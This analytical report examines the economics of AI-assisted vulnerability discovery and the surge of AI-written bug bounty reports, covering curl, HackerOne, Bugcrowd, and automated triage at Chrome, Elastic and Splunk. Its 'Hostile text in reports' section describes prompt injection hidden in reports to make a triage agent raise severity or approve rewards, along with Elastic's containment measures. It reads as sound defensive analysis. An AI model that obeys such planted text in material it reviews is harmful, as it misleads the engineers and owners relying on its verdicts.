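| Cost per validated Firefox vulnerability | $480 to $3,450 | Calculated, mostly from assumptions |

### Firefox 150

Mozilla then built its own search system. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mythos Preview found 271 flaws for Firefox 150, of which 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

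Mozilla's earlier attempts with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code, produced too many false positives to use at scale. The new system prompts an agent to find a bug in a given file and build a test that triggers it. Mozilla runs many of these agents at once, each on a temporary virtual machine, on top of its existing fuzzing systems.

The rest of the pipeline decides where to search, removes findings that match known bugs, tracks the others, and takes them through triage, fixing and release. Mozilla's engineers had to build it around Firefox's own code and procedures and refined it with the developers who received the bugs, but switching to a better model afterwards was easy.

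Mozilla saves money by generally not writing exploits to prove a bug's impact. If a crash reveals a dangerous kind of memory error, Mozilla assumes an attacker could exploit it with enough effort and rates the bug accordingly.

Mozilla published neither its model spending nor the number of candidates it rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate a cost per flaw for Firefox 150. The labour cost was clearly large, since more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. If each had spent one eight-hour day on it at $100 an hour, labour would have cost $80,000, or about $190 for each of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April 2026. The true figure must be much higher, since Mozilla describes long days over several months. Outside reporters supplied only 41 of those bugs.

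### Newer figures from 2026

Generation has become much cheaper on some tasks. In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, which sells automated vulnerability discovery, reports testing models on a critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that was not in their training data. The best model available eight months earlier had used 25 hours and $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. But Xint already knew that V8 contained the flaw, so the $4.24, much like the cost of the $50 run, leaves out the cost of searching code where there is nothing to find.

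The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave four agents the same ten tasks from a benchmark of real flaws in C and C++ projects, and included the cost of failed runs. OpenCode solved all ten for $8.58, or $0.86 per solved task. EnIGMA, using the same DeepSeek model with an added tool for navigating code, solved two for $58.22, or $29 per solved task. Each agent and model combination ran only once per task, so luck may explain some of the gap. Each task supplied a program known to contain a flaw and the harness for reaching it, so a live search would cost more.

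Searching less code also saves money. The system in *OpenAnt* (2026) scanned eight projects for $1,461 after filtering out functions it judged unreachable. *OpenAnt* estimates that analysing every function would have cost about $23,700.

Checking findings has not become cheaper as quickly as generating them. *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate by Contrast Security, a security software vendor, that scanning two million lines of code costs about $315 in tokens and triaging the results costs $128,000. Vendors have reasons to publish dramatic numbers, and the ratio of triage cost to scanning cost would be much smaller for a system that tests its own findings.

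The largest published budget is OpenAI's, at $1.2 million in API costs. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, 4 November 2026) reports that this paid for one run of OpenAI's system, which validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and notes that the model was unreleased.

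That is more than the OpenBSD average, but OpenAI's figure includes a working exploit and a proposed patch, while the OpenBSD figure covers only a finding that a model has checked. In March, Anthropic paid about $2,000 for each crude browser exploit, not counting the cost of finding the flaw, although a browser and a kernel are different targets.

As with DARPA's $152 per task, the average cost depends on what counts as a success. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them. Dividing the cost by all 1,724 gives about $700 each. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. A bounty programme would probably treat those as duplicates. If that third refers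 to the 948 exploited flaws, about 630 were new and cost around $1,900 each.

The $1.2 million excludes the cost of Linux maintainers' time to review the patches. If reviewing each patch took four hours at $150 an hour, that would add $600 per flaw, and reviewing all 948 patches would take one person about two years.

Pesoli and colleagues warn that most published campaigns come from well-funded organisations with strong reasons to report success, so the average researcher may do worse. Even at OpenAI's cost of $1,280 per flaw, a researcher who reported first two-thirds of the time would need bounties averaging $1,920 to break even. HackerOne's average bounty in 2025 was $1,090, so such a search would lose money in an ordinary programme, but it could be very profitable in one that pays $10,000 for a kernel exploit.

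## Why reports multiplied, and how many are real

A researcher who pays for a real search needs bounties large enough to cover its cost. Someone can also skip the search, have a language model write up a suspected flaw, and leave the software's owner to find out whether it exists. Maintainers use the word "slop" for plausible AI-written reports that nobody checked and that describe no real vulnerability.

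### When an unchecked report pays

Sending an unchecked report makes money on average when

p × R > c

where p is the chance that the report earns the reward, R is the reward, and c is the cost of writing and sending it. The chance p combines two chances from the earlier payoff formula, that of being valid and that of being first. Dividing both sides by R gives the lowest chance worth taking, c ÷ R. With a $500 reward and $200 worth of writing time, that is 40 percent. If a model writes the report for $5, it is 1 percent.

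When reports become cheaper to write, false reports multiply even if nobody finds any new flaws. Suppose outsiders can find ten flaws in a programme's software, each worth $500, for a total of $5,000. People keep sending reports as long as the average one makes money, and stop once their combined costs reach $5,000. If a report costs $200 to write, they send 25, and if it costs $5, they send 1,000. The owner pays for ten in either case, so the valid rate drops from 40 percent to 1 percent. If each check costs the owner $100, the bill for checking rises from $2,500 to $100,000.

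Cheap writing also weakens the sender's reason to check. A sender who checks first avoids the cost of writing up suspicions that turn out to be false. Leaving duplicates aside, a check that costs k is worth making only when

k < (1 − p) × (c + d)

where d is whatever a false report costs the sender in lost reputation or other penalties. Take a suspicion with a 10 percent chance of being right and no penalty for being wrong. When a report costs $200 to write, checking first saves $180 on average, so a $100 check is worthwhile. When a report costs $5, checking saves $4.50. The reward doesn't appear in this condition, so a higher bounty gives nobody a reason to check more carefully.

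Platforms try to raise d by deducting reputation points. But Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the file-transfer tool curl, pointed out in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that new users can open another account the following week.

Many senders don't make this calculation. Stenberg thought a lot of them believed they were helping. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* (2026) quotes Ross McKerchar, head of security at the cybersecurity company Sophos, as saying that even seasoned researchers were "sometimes getting led on by the agents". People who overestimate p will send reports at a loss.

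Some senders want something other than the reward. Bugcrowd linked a number of accounts to security firms that appeared to be using its triage staff to train AI systems. The firms sent thin reports from several fake accounts and used the verdicts to teach a model which findings are valid. A rejection is as useful for this purpose as an acceptance, so such a firm has a reason to send reports even to a programme that pays nothing. Bugcrowd also found newcomers who ran AI tools without checking the output, and automated pipelines that sent near-identical reports in bulk.

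### What platforms and owners counted

HackerOne puts the change in February 2026, when more advanced models came out. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) calls January the "human-only submission era", which can't be literally true, since HackerOne had already counted hackbot reports in 2025. The Node.js project, which makes software for running JavaScript on servers, was also getting more reports than its security team could handle before February. It received over 30 between 15 December and 15 January, with a marked increase in poor ones.

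Volume clearly jumped after February, though. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76 percent more than a year earlier. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) reports that the share of valid submissions has held steady at about 25 percent. That implies valid reports rose from about 6,700 to 11,700 and invalid ones from about 20,000 to 35,200. The share of valid reports rated high or critical rose from between 26 and 28 percent to 32 percent, so serious findings roughly doubled, from about 1,800 to 3,750.

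These figures come from HackerOne's co-founder, and HackerOne (2026) also used them in April to launch a product that validates findings. They don't fit easily with the company's annual totals. Valid reports rose only from 84,900 in the year to June 2025 to 92,194 in the year to June 2026. If they had grown by 76 percent starting in February, the second total would have been about 112,000. Perhaps many reports from the spring were still waiting for a verdict in June, or the valid rate fell after March.

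Submissions kept growing. HackerOne reported in June that they were 92 percent higher than a year earlier. Lee reported that third-quarter submissions were 130 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025, and wrote that the ratio of good reports to bad was improving, but didn't publish the share of reports that were valid.

Bugcrowd's best-known figure measures its queue of reports waiting for a decision. The queue grew by more than 334 percent in three weeks around the beginning of March 2026, which Bugcrowd attributes almost entirely to low-quality submissions. Computing reported this as a quadrupling of submissions, but a queue can grow much faster than submissions do. Suppose 1,000 reports are waiting and staff clear 1,000 a day. If submissions rise from 1,000 to 1,160 a day, 4,360 reports will be waiting after three weeks, so a 16 percent rise in submissions will have lengthened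 the queue by 336 percent. Bugcrowd didn't publish how many reports arrived, so the increase in submissions could be anywhere from modest to enormous. In 2025 Bugcrowd had been receiving about 500 more submissions a week than before without a spike in slop, according to *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*.

Software owners saw similar growth. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that by March the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, but it doesn't give totals or the share that were valid. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) reports that the company, which makes search and monitoring software, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. At that pace, its total for 2026 would be at least four times its annual average for those two years.

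### curl before and after the bounty

Stenberg has published counts of curl's security reports throughout this period, so outsiders can follow one project as it moved from a paid programme to an unpaid one. He estimates that curl is installed about thirty billion times, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. No company owns the project. Seven people handle its security reports, and most of them don't work on curl full time.

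The curl bounty began in 2019. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, and Stenberg considered it a success. But the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had fallen from about 15 percent before 2025 to about 5 percent in the first half of that year. Two reports arrived in an average week, and about a fifth of them were obvious AI slop. In one early example, the sender of a report labeled "Critical" complained that the code changes for a known curl vulnerability were "disclosed on the internet", although open-source projects normally publish their code changes.

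Three quarters of the reports were neither recognisable slop nor real vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had written some of these too, but he couldn't prove it.

Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work. When 15 percent of reports were valid, the curl team handled about seven reports for each real vulnerability and spent 10 to 80 hours on them. At 5 percent, it handled twenty and spent 30 to 240 hours. Some of the volunteers had only about three hours a week for the project.

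Reports to curl then rose to three or four a week, and the programme's lifetime total approached 600. Stenberg counted six new reports in his weekly email *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, two of them slop and one real. According to Bugcrowd, curl received 20 submissions in early 2026, and none described a vulnerability. The project announced the end of the bounty in January and stopped paying on 1 February, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards.

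Stenberg had considered this step in July 2025 but noted that it would put off some skilled professionals and might not stop people who sent bad reports thinking they were helping.

The number of reports fell at first. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that fewer were arriving, though some slop still came in. Two weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub on the day it stopped paying for reports, and Stenberg thought some senders might not have found the new address yet. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

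Reports then rose far above their old level, and their quality was much better. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg counted an average of one report every 20 hours. A few days later, in *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that 15 to 16 percent of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, the same share as in 2024 or slightly higher. Almost every report showed signs of AI use.

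In the first half of 2025, curl received a report of a real vulnerability about once every ten weeks. By April 2026 it was receiving more than one a week. Reports that did not describe a vulnerability also increased, from about two a week to seven, but they were better written than before and often pointed to a real non-security bug.

The load kept growing through May. According to *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, Curl received 18 reports in one day, as many as it used to get in two months. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) put the rate of reports at four to five times that of 2024. He wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

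The team closed its intake for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reports that nothing urgent came up and that the maintainers had time for other work again. He expected a wave of saved-up reports in August, but only seven arrived in the first week after reopening, one of them a real vulnerability (*[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). That was close to the April rate. Projects that stayed open in July saw no real drop in reports.

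### Better models and the end of the money

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether ending the bounty improved the reports to curl, because three things changed within a few weeks: the money stopped, the reporting address moved twice, and much better models came out. Ending the bounty could have contributed, since by the condition above, nobody who cares only about money will send a report when R is zero, however easy it is to write. The fall in February fits this explanation.

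Other projects' experience suggests that the models caused much of the improvement. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other maintainers saw the same trend, people from more than 25 projects, including the Linux kernel, Django, Wireshark and Firefox, said yes. Most of these projects are not known to have made a change like curl's that winter, and Mozilla still paid for Firefox flaws. The poll was informal, and people who had seen the trend were probably more likely to answer. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, also saw less slop and more valid AI-assisted reports, according to *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work*.

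curl also received good AI-assisted reports while it was still paying bounties. All three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in December 2025 were found with AI-powered tools.

Rice attributes curl's recovery to skilled researchers adopting better tools. This is plausible, but Rice doesn't mention that curl had stopped paying bounties before the reports improved. HackerOne earns money from bounty programmes, so it has an interest in leaving that out.

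### Nextcloud and Google

Low-quality reports remained a problem for some programmes that kept paying bounties. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April 2026 because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports", according to Computing. The company hoped to reopen it once it had better filters. Stenberg announced the same month that slop had disappeared from curl.

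Google's open-source programme started in 2022 and covered code that Google publishes itself, with rewards from $100 to $31,337. By March 2026 the team was complaining of reports that contained hallucinations about how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and reports of bugs with little effect on security. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that Google responded by demanding stronger proof.

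This was not enough, and on 1 October Google suspended the programme until 2027 because of "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), Google will still handle reports it had already received and new ones about attacks on its software supply chain. It plans to redesign the programme and give an update in the first quarter of 2027. In the meantime, it is directing researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for patches.

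The contrast with curl is the best evidence that money attracts slop. All three organisations publish open-source code that anyone can scan with the same AI tools, but only the two that still paid complained of mostly worthless reports. The comparison is far from controlled, though. Google's programme covers many projects of very different quality, and curl may have had more experienced reporters by 2026. Firefox also shows that a project can pay and still receive good reports.

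Ending the bounty may have affected the quality of reports, but it did not keep their number down. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the paid programme had found in its first six years.

### Slop, duplicates and minor flaws

Three kinds of report have multiplied: slop, duplicates, and reports of minor flaws. The duplicates and reports of minor flaws are accurate, and they would keep arriving even if senders checked every report.

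Duplicates multiply when many people run similar tools on the same code. Suppose 50 people scan the same project and each has a 40 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. On average 20 of them will report it, and the owner will pay only one. All 20 reports are correct, but if only new flaws count as valid, the valid rate is 5 percent, the same as curl's in its worst period. With a $500 reward, the average report still earns $25, so anyone who can write one for $5 has a reason to try. The average sender would lose money only if people sent more than 100 reports of the same flaw.

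Lee writes that in HackerOne's data, programmes covering open-source code received even more reports than other public programmes, partly because several researchers run AI scanners on the same code. Stenberg also noticed very detailed duplicates at curl, too alike for people to have written them independently.

The race to report first also leads some people to file reports before they have any proof. Bugcrowd found people using automation to claim common types of flaw as soon as a new programme opened, without showing that the flaw did any harm, a practice it calls squatting.

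Minor flaws take up time because somebody has to decide how serious they are. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, Stenberg reported that many of the well-written AI reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. A week later the team confirmed a seventh vulnerability for its next release, then reclassified it as "just a bug". The project later joined Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software. Of the scanner's 45 reports, 5 described vulnerabilities and 36 were "just bugs".

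A working proof of concept would filter out most slop, but it wouldn't help much with reports of real bugs that may not be security risks. The test does trigger the bug, and the disagreement is about whether an attacker could gain anything from it. Every vulnerability that curl has confirmed in the last few years was of low or medium severity, and it last published a high-severity one in October 2023. GitHub also receives valid submissions about gaps in documentation or possible extra protections, issues that pose no significant risk. Curl now handles minor flaws in public like ordinary bugs, which spares the team the secrecy and extra paperwork of a security report.

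### Why the valid rates disagree

Published valid rates range from about 5 percent to nearly 50 percent, partly because each organisation counts differently:

| Reports counted | What counted as real | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions to HackerOne, March 2026 | Confirmed as exploitable | About 25% |
| Reports to Elastic that passed HackerOne's automatic filter | Not rejected at first analysis | About 30% |
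| All reports to Google's open-source programme, 2025 | Earned a reward | 32% |
| XBOW's reports that owners had decided by June 2025 | Accepted by the owner | 49% |
| All reports to curl, first half of 2025 | Confirmed vulnerability | About 5% |
| All reports to curl, April 2026 | Confirmed vulnerability | 15–16% |

Counting duplicates as real raises XBOW's share of real reports from 49 to 72 percent. Including bugs that aren't vulnerabilities would greatly raise curl's rate and the 20 percent that Mozilla accepted from Anthropic's first Firefox campaign.

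The measured share of real reports also depends on when they are counted. Elastic's 30 percent excludes submissions that HackerOne's software had already filtered out, so the share of all submissions that are real must be lower. The 30 percent is also the share that an AI system passed on for further work, before a human had made the final decision.

Some software attracts more mistaken reports. Elastic's products make web requests on an administrator's instructions, which looks like a known type of attack to someone who doesn't know the product. People also report that Elastic's source code is visible, although much of it is open source. About 40 percent of the reports Elastic receives about crashing or overloading its software only describe sending a huge number of requests, which its rules exclude. Its acceptance rates range from below 10 percent for some types of flaw to over 50 percent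 for others.

HackerOne's 25 percent is also an average over thousands of programmes, and Lee reports that AI-driven volume hit public programmes harder than private ones. Suppose private and public programmes each received 10,000 reports in total, with valid rates of 30 and 20 percent. If the private ones then received 12,000 at 40 percent and the public ones 24,000 at 17.5 percent, the overall rate would still be 25 percent, but the number of invalid reports to public programmes would have risen from 8,000 to 19,800.

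## Checking reports

Reports wait in a queue until somebody checks them, so the length of the wait depends on how fast they arrive and how fast the staff can work. Suppose one engineer does nothing but triage for eight hours a day and spends 30 minutes on each report, which allows 16 checks a day. If reports arrive at random and checking times vary a lot, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to verdict:

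average time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reports the engineer can check in a day and λ is the number that arrive. With 12 arrivals a day, the average report takes a quarter of a working day. With 15, it takes a full day, so 25 percent more reports make the wait four times as long. With 17, the formula no longer applies. The engineer falls one report further behind every day, and the wait keeps growing until fewer reports arrive or someone else helps.

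### Hours per real flaw

The checking time per real flaw is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are valid. At 30 minutes a report, that is 2 hours when 25 percent of reports are valid and 10 hours when 5 percent are.

Many owners need more than 30 minutes to check a report. Elastic says a typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. At Splunk, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, a report could take two or three hours and a complex one five or six, according to Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*. If 5 percent of reports are valid, three hours per report means 60 hours of work for each real flaw.

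The division assumes that real and false reports take equally long to check. Ellis (2026) points out in *Needle problem?* that obvious junk is quick to close, while a false report that looks real takes a skilled person an hour to disprove. Good writing used to give triage staff some help, because it often reflected careful work. Now anyone can generate a well-written report, and the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) concludes that the bottleneck is deciding whether a well-structured report describes an actual flaw.

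Checking reports can take more work even when a smaller share of them are invalid. Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, recounts a conference talk about Microsoft's queue, which now receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42 percent and has since fallen to 24 percent, but that is still 2,400 reports a month. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw does not exist, so these reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, enough to occupy 15 full-time engineers. At the old volume of about 1,000 reports a month, even a 42 percent share would have taken only about 420 hours.

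### Chrome's automated triage

Google's Chrome team used to triage reports mostly by hand, at 5 to 30 minutes or more each. It now uses a combination of fixed rules and AI models that takes each report through four steps:

1. **Filter.** The system removes spam and duplicates and checks that the report clearly describes a security flaw in Chrome.
2. **Reproduce.** It looks for a proof of concept and runs it on the operating system and browser versions that the flaw affects. It attaches the results, such as a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed.
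3. **Enrich.** It adds a severity rating and the point at which the flaw first entered the code. Google made its severity guidelines clearer so that software could apply them, and developers can still change a rating.
4. **Assign.** It sends the report to the right part of the project and to the person responsible for it.

Reproducing a flaw provides the strongest evidence, since a browser either crashes or doesn't, however convincing the report is. This suits Chrome, where many flaws corrupt memory, but a crash test can't catch flaws like the online shop's invoice flaw. Chrome's developers also give the models files that describe which parts of the browser should trust which others.

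Google estimates that the process saves "hundreds of hours of developer time per month", though it says this is hard to measure. Saving 300 hours, for example, would equal 600 manual checks of 30 minutes each, or 3,600 of five minutes each. Google did not publish how many reports the system handled or how many real flaws it rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether saving that time made the checks less accurate.

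### Elastic's agent

Elastic has published much more about its system, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude and receives only the reports that pass HackerOne's AI. The agent works in eight stages. It summarises the claim, decides whether the behaviour is a flaw, and assesses who could realistically exploit it. It then checks whether Elastic still supports the affected version, calculates a CVSS score, determines whether it can reproduce the flaw automatically, recommends an action, and re-examines its own reasoning.

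Elastic considers the third stage the most important. The agent has to identify a realistic attacker, work out what that attacker can already do, and check whether the attack needs an unusual configuration. If only an administrator can carry out the attack, and administrators can already read the same data legitimately, the attacker gains almost nothing.

A second agent then reviews the analysis. It reads the original report and calculates its own severity score before it sees the first agent's conclusions. In testing, it caught mistakes in roughly 15 percent of cases, including severity scores that followed the researcher's claim. In over 30 percent of analyses, early versions of the system had repeated the report's description without verifying it. If the two agents fundamentally disagree, the system stops and gives both opinions to an engineer.

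When the analysis recommends it, a separate machine installs Elastic's software and follows the researcher's steps. About half of these attempts confirm the finding. The others either show that the software is working as intended or fail, often because the researcher tested an old version. An engineer makes the final decision on every report.

### Hostile text in reports

Every report contains text from a stranger, and a language model may treat part of that text as instructions. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. For example, a sender could hide a sentence in a report telling the agent to raise the severity or approve a reward.

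Elastic's main defence limits what a deceived agent could do. The agent can only write its results to storage. A separate program holds the access key for HackerOne and posts the results as an internal comment, which the researcher can't see. The agent starts every run from the same instructions and does not learn from earlier reports, so a series of misleading reports can't gradually change its standards.

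Reproduction is riskier because it means running a stranger's steps. Elastic runs them in a sealed container with no internet access, a small amount of memory and a five-minute limit. The machine hosting it shuts down after 30 minutes and keeps nothing.

These measures protect the systems better than the verdict. A misleading report could still lead to a misleading comment, which an engineer might believe. The second agent reduces that risk, but it reads the same report and could be misled too.

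### What it costs

Analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report. Reproduction adds $0.80 to $4.90 for about 30 percent of reports. The average cost per report is therefore between about $0.74 and $2.62, which is consistent with Elastic's figure of roughly $2. At $100 an hour, checking a report by hand would cost $50 to $100.

The full saving is smaller because an engineer still has to read the agent's analysis, which Elastic says takes minutes. If it takes ten minutes, the total is about $19 per report.

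### What agreement leaves out

Elastic tuned its agent on 3,317 past reports with known outcomes. Elastic began with a sample of 300, studied every mistake, added rules and tested again. Over five rounds, accuracy on the sample rose from 75 to 84 percent. Precision, the share of reports accepted by the agent that engineers had also accepted, rose from 52 to 68 percent. Elastic then ran the agent on all the reports and found problems that had not appeared in the sample, such as the agent being too skeptical of cross-site scripting.

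In a test on 764 reports with known outcomes, the agent's decisions matched those of Elastic's engineers 85 percent of the time. The match rate is a poor measure when most reports have the same outcome. If engineers reject 75 percent of reports, a program that rejects everything matches their decisions 75 percent of the time and finds no flaws.

The missing figure is recall, the share of real flaws that the agent accepts. Elastic didn't publish it, and accuracy and precision do not determine it unless the share of real reports in the sample is also known. With 84 percent accuracy and 68 percent precision, the possibilities vary widely:

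| Share of the sample that was real | Share of real reports accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 38% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 30% | 88% |

Measuring an agent by its agreement with engineers' past verdicts also assumes that those verdicts were correct. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports that had received different verdicts. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60 percent of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25 percent. Some of these differences may be justified, since similar text can describe different software. But an agent that matched every past verdict would also copy any favouritism in them.

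The 85 percent may also be too high, because Elastic wrote its rules using its whole report history, which probably included the 764 test reports. Elastic says that performance on new reports is the number that matters. That will be hard to measure, because engineers now read the agent's analysis before they decide, and it may sway them. Elastic argues that human review means the agent's accuracy affects "efficiency, not safety". Yet it says that a report's framing misleads human analysts, and a polished analysis could do the same.

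Nitu evaluates Splunk's system by tracking verdicts that people later changed, cases they reopened and reports wrongly matched to earlier ones, rather than quoting a single accuracy figure. Over two months and hundreds of reviewed test runs, the early patterns of error disappeared. These measures would reveal some missed flaws, but only when somebody looked at the case again.

### How the base rate limits a filter

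The usefulness of any filter depends on the base rate, the share of reports that were real before filtering. Suppose a filter is right 85 percent of the time on both real and false reports, and 10,000 reports arrive:

| | 5% real | 25% real |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports received | 500 | 2,500 |
| Real reports passed | 425 | 2,125 |
| False reports passed | 1,425 | 1,125 |
| Share of passed reports that are real | 23% | 65% |
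| Real reports dropped | 75 | 375 |
| Hours to check what passes, at 30 minutes each | 925 | 1,625 |

Checking all 10,000 reports without the filter would take 5,000 hours, so the filter saves a great deal of work in both cases. But when only 5 percent of reports are real, more than three quarters of those that pass are still false. For half of the passing reports to be real, the filter would have to reject about 95.5 percent of false reports while passing 85 percent of real ones. The filter also drops 15 percent of the real flaws in both cases.

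Few models are equally good at recognising valid reports and rejecting invalid ones. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 classify publicly disclosed HackerOne reports as valid or invalid. It was right 82 percent of the time, but it recognised 91 percent of valid reports and only 28 percent of invalid ones. Because 86 percent of the reports were valid, labelling every report valid would have been more accurate. In a queue where 25 percent of reports are valid, a filter with GPT-5's error rates would raise that share to only about 30 percent.

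Information about past decisions made AI models much better at checking reports. For reports about leaked information, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 similar past reports and reviewers' reasons for rejecting the invalid ones. It then recognised 86 percent of invalid reports, up from 29 percent, and still recognised 89 percent of valid ones. In the same queue, that would raise the share of real reports from 25 to 67 percent. Elastic also found that giving its agent the acceptance rate for each type of flaw improved it more than any other change.

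A second filter helps less if it repeats the first one's mistakes, as AI reviewers often do. If two 85 percent filters made independent mistakes, they would raise the share of real reports in a pile from 5 percent to 63 percent, although they would drop 28 percent of the real flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents, some of them instructed to attack the claim, that unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

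### The cost of rejecting a real flaw

According to Ellis, checking a false report wastes an hour, but rejecting a real one leaves the flaw open and convinces the researcher that submitting reports isn't worth the effort. Someone else may then find the flaw and exploit it instead of reporting it. Bugcrowd therefore designed its queues to avoid rejecting real reports, even if that meant checking a great many false ones.

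The reasoning is the owner's version of the sender's break-even calculation. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > k

where p is the chance that a report is real, L is the loss from missing the flaw and k is the cost of the check. If a check costs $100 and missing a critical flaw would cost $100,000, it pays to check any report with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being real. Ellis still supports this principle but thinks it breaks down when plausible false reports arrive in enormous numbers. The calculation leaves out the other reports in the queue, which have to wait while an engineer checks the weak one.

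Human reviewers also sometimes do harm by rejecting reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Windows Shortcut Flaw Exploited by 11 State-Sponsored Groups* reports that Microsoft declined to patch a flaw in Windows shortcut files that groups from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had been using since 2017. Microsoft mitigated it in November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues Unannounced Patch*. The refusal left Windows users exposed for longer to attacks that had already begun.

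A report can also fail to reach triage. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how Apple's limit on open reports blocked a start-up from submitting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac.

Splunk's system tries to prevent wrong rejections by requiring proof before it rejects a report. To close a report as a duplicate, for instance, it must show that the report has the same underlying cause as another. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the case stays open for a person to review. This helps keep reports of real flaws from being dismissed, but it leaves more reports for people to check.

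Appeals are another safeguard. Intigriti's *How to appeal a bug bounty submission* explains that researchers can ask for mediation if they think the platform's staff wrongly closed or downgraded a report. This only helps researchers who are willing to argue, and people with worthless reports can argue too. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a Node.js maintainer who triages 20 to 40 reports a week complains of researchers and AI agents that escalate until somebody gives in. After accepting too many false reports, the maintainer now demands far stronger evidence. A stricter standard saves time but makes it more likely that a real flaw will be rejected.

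### Triage as a product

HackerOne offers triage as a paid extra. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI system reviews each report within about 5 to 15 minutes. It can forward the report to the staff who validate findings, ask the researcher for more information, close the report, or leave the decision to a person. Its automatic acknowledgement counts towards HackerOne's target for a first response, so researchers can't tell much from a fast first response about how soon they will get a verdict.

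Lee reports that agents now process close to half of all submissions, mainly clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no action. In October 2026, HackerOne moved about 2.4 times as many reports out of the "new" state as a year earlier, and validated 92 percent of new critical reports within 24 hours. Submissions had grown 2.3-fold in the third quarter, so triage seems to have roughly kept pace.

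HackerOne says its agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but it hasn't published their error rate. If agents closed half of the reports in a month as busy as March 2026 and were wrong 1 percent of the time, they would wrongly close about 235 reports. A person reviews an automatically closed report if the researcher comments on it.

Bugcrowd also uses AI to sort, match and route reports. It does not try to detect AI writing, because Bugcrowd considers the detectors too unreliable and some of the best research now uses AI.

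### Who goes first

When staff can't check every report promptly, they usually prioritize by severity. GitLab, for example, takes the most severe reports first and then the oldest. This works only if the severity ratings are roughly right before anyone has checked the reports.

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software. Owners and researchers had already agreed on a severity score for each. With the best prompt, the models chose the right severity level for just under 50 percent of reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39 percent. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45 percent of reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

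The models tended to treat harm that a researcher said "could" happen as proven, and to assume the worst when a report left something out. These errors would push minor flaws ahead of serious ones. The newest model was DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, so 2026 systems may do better.

Bugcrowd has added the researcher's record as another criterion. Its "priority queue bypass" gives faster triage and a visible badge to researchers with a long history of accurate reports. The threshold depends on accuracy, volume and consistency, but Bugcrowd keeps the details secret. HackerOne's routing system also uses a researcher's record.

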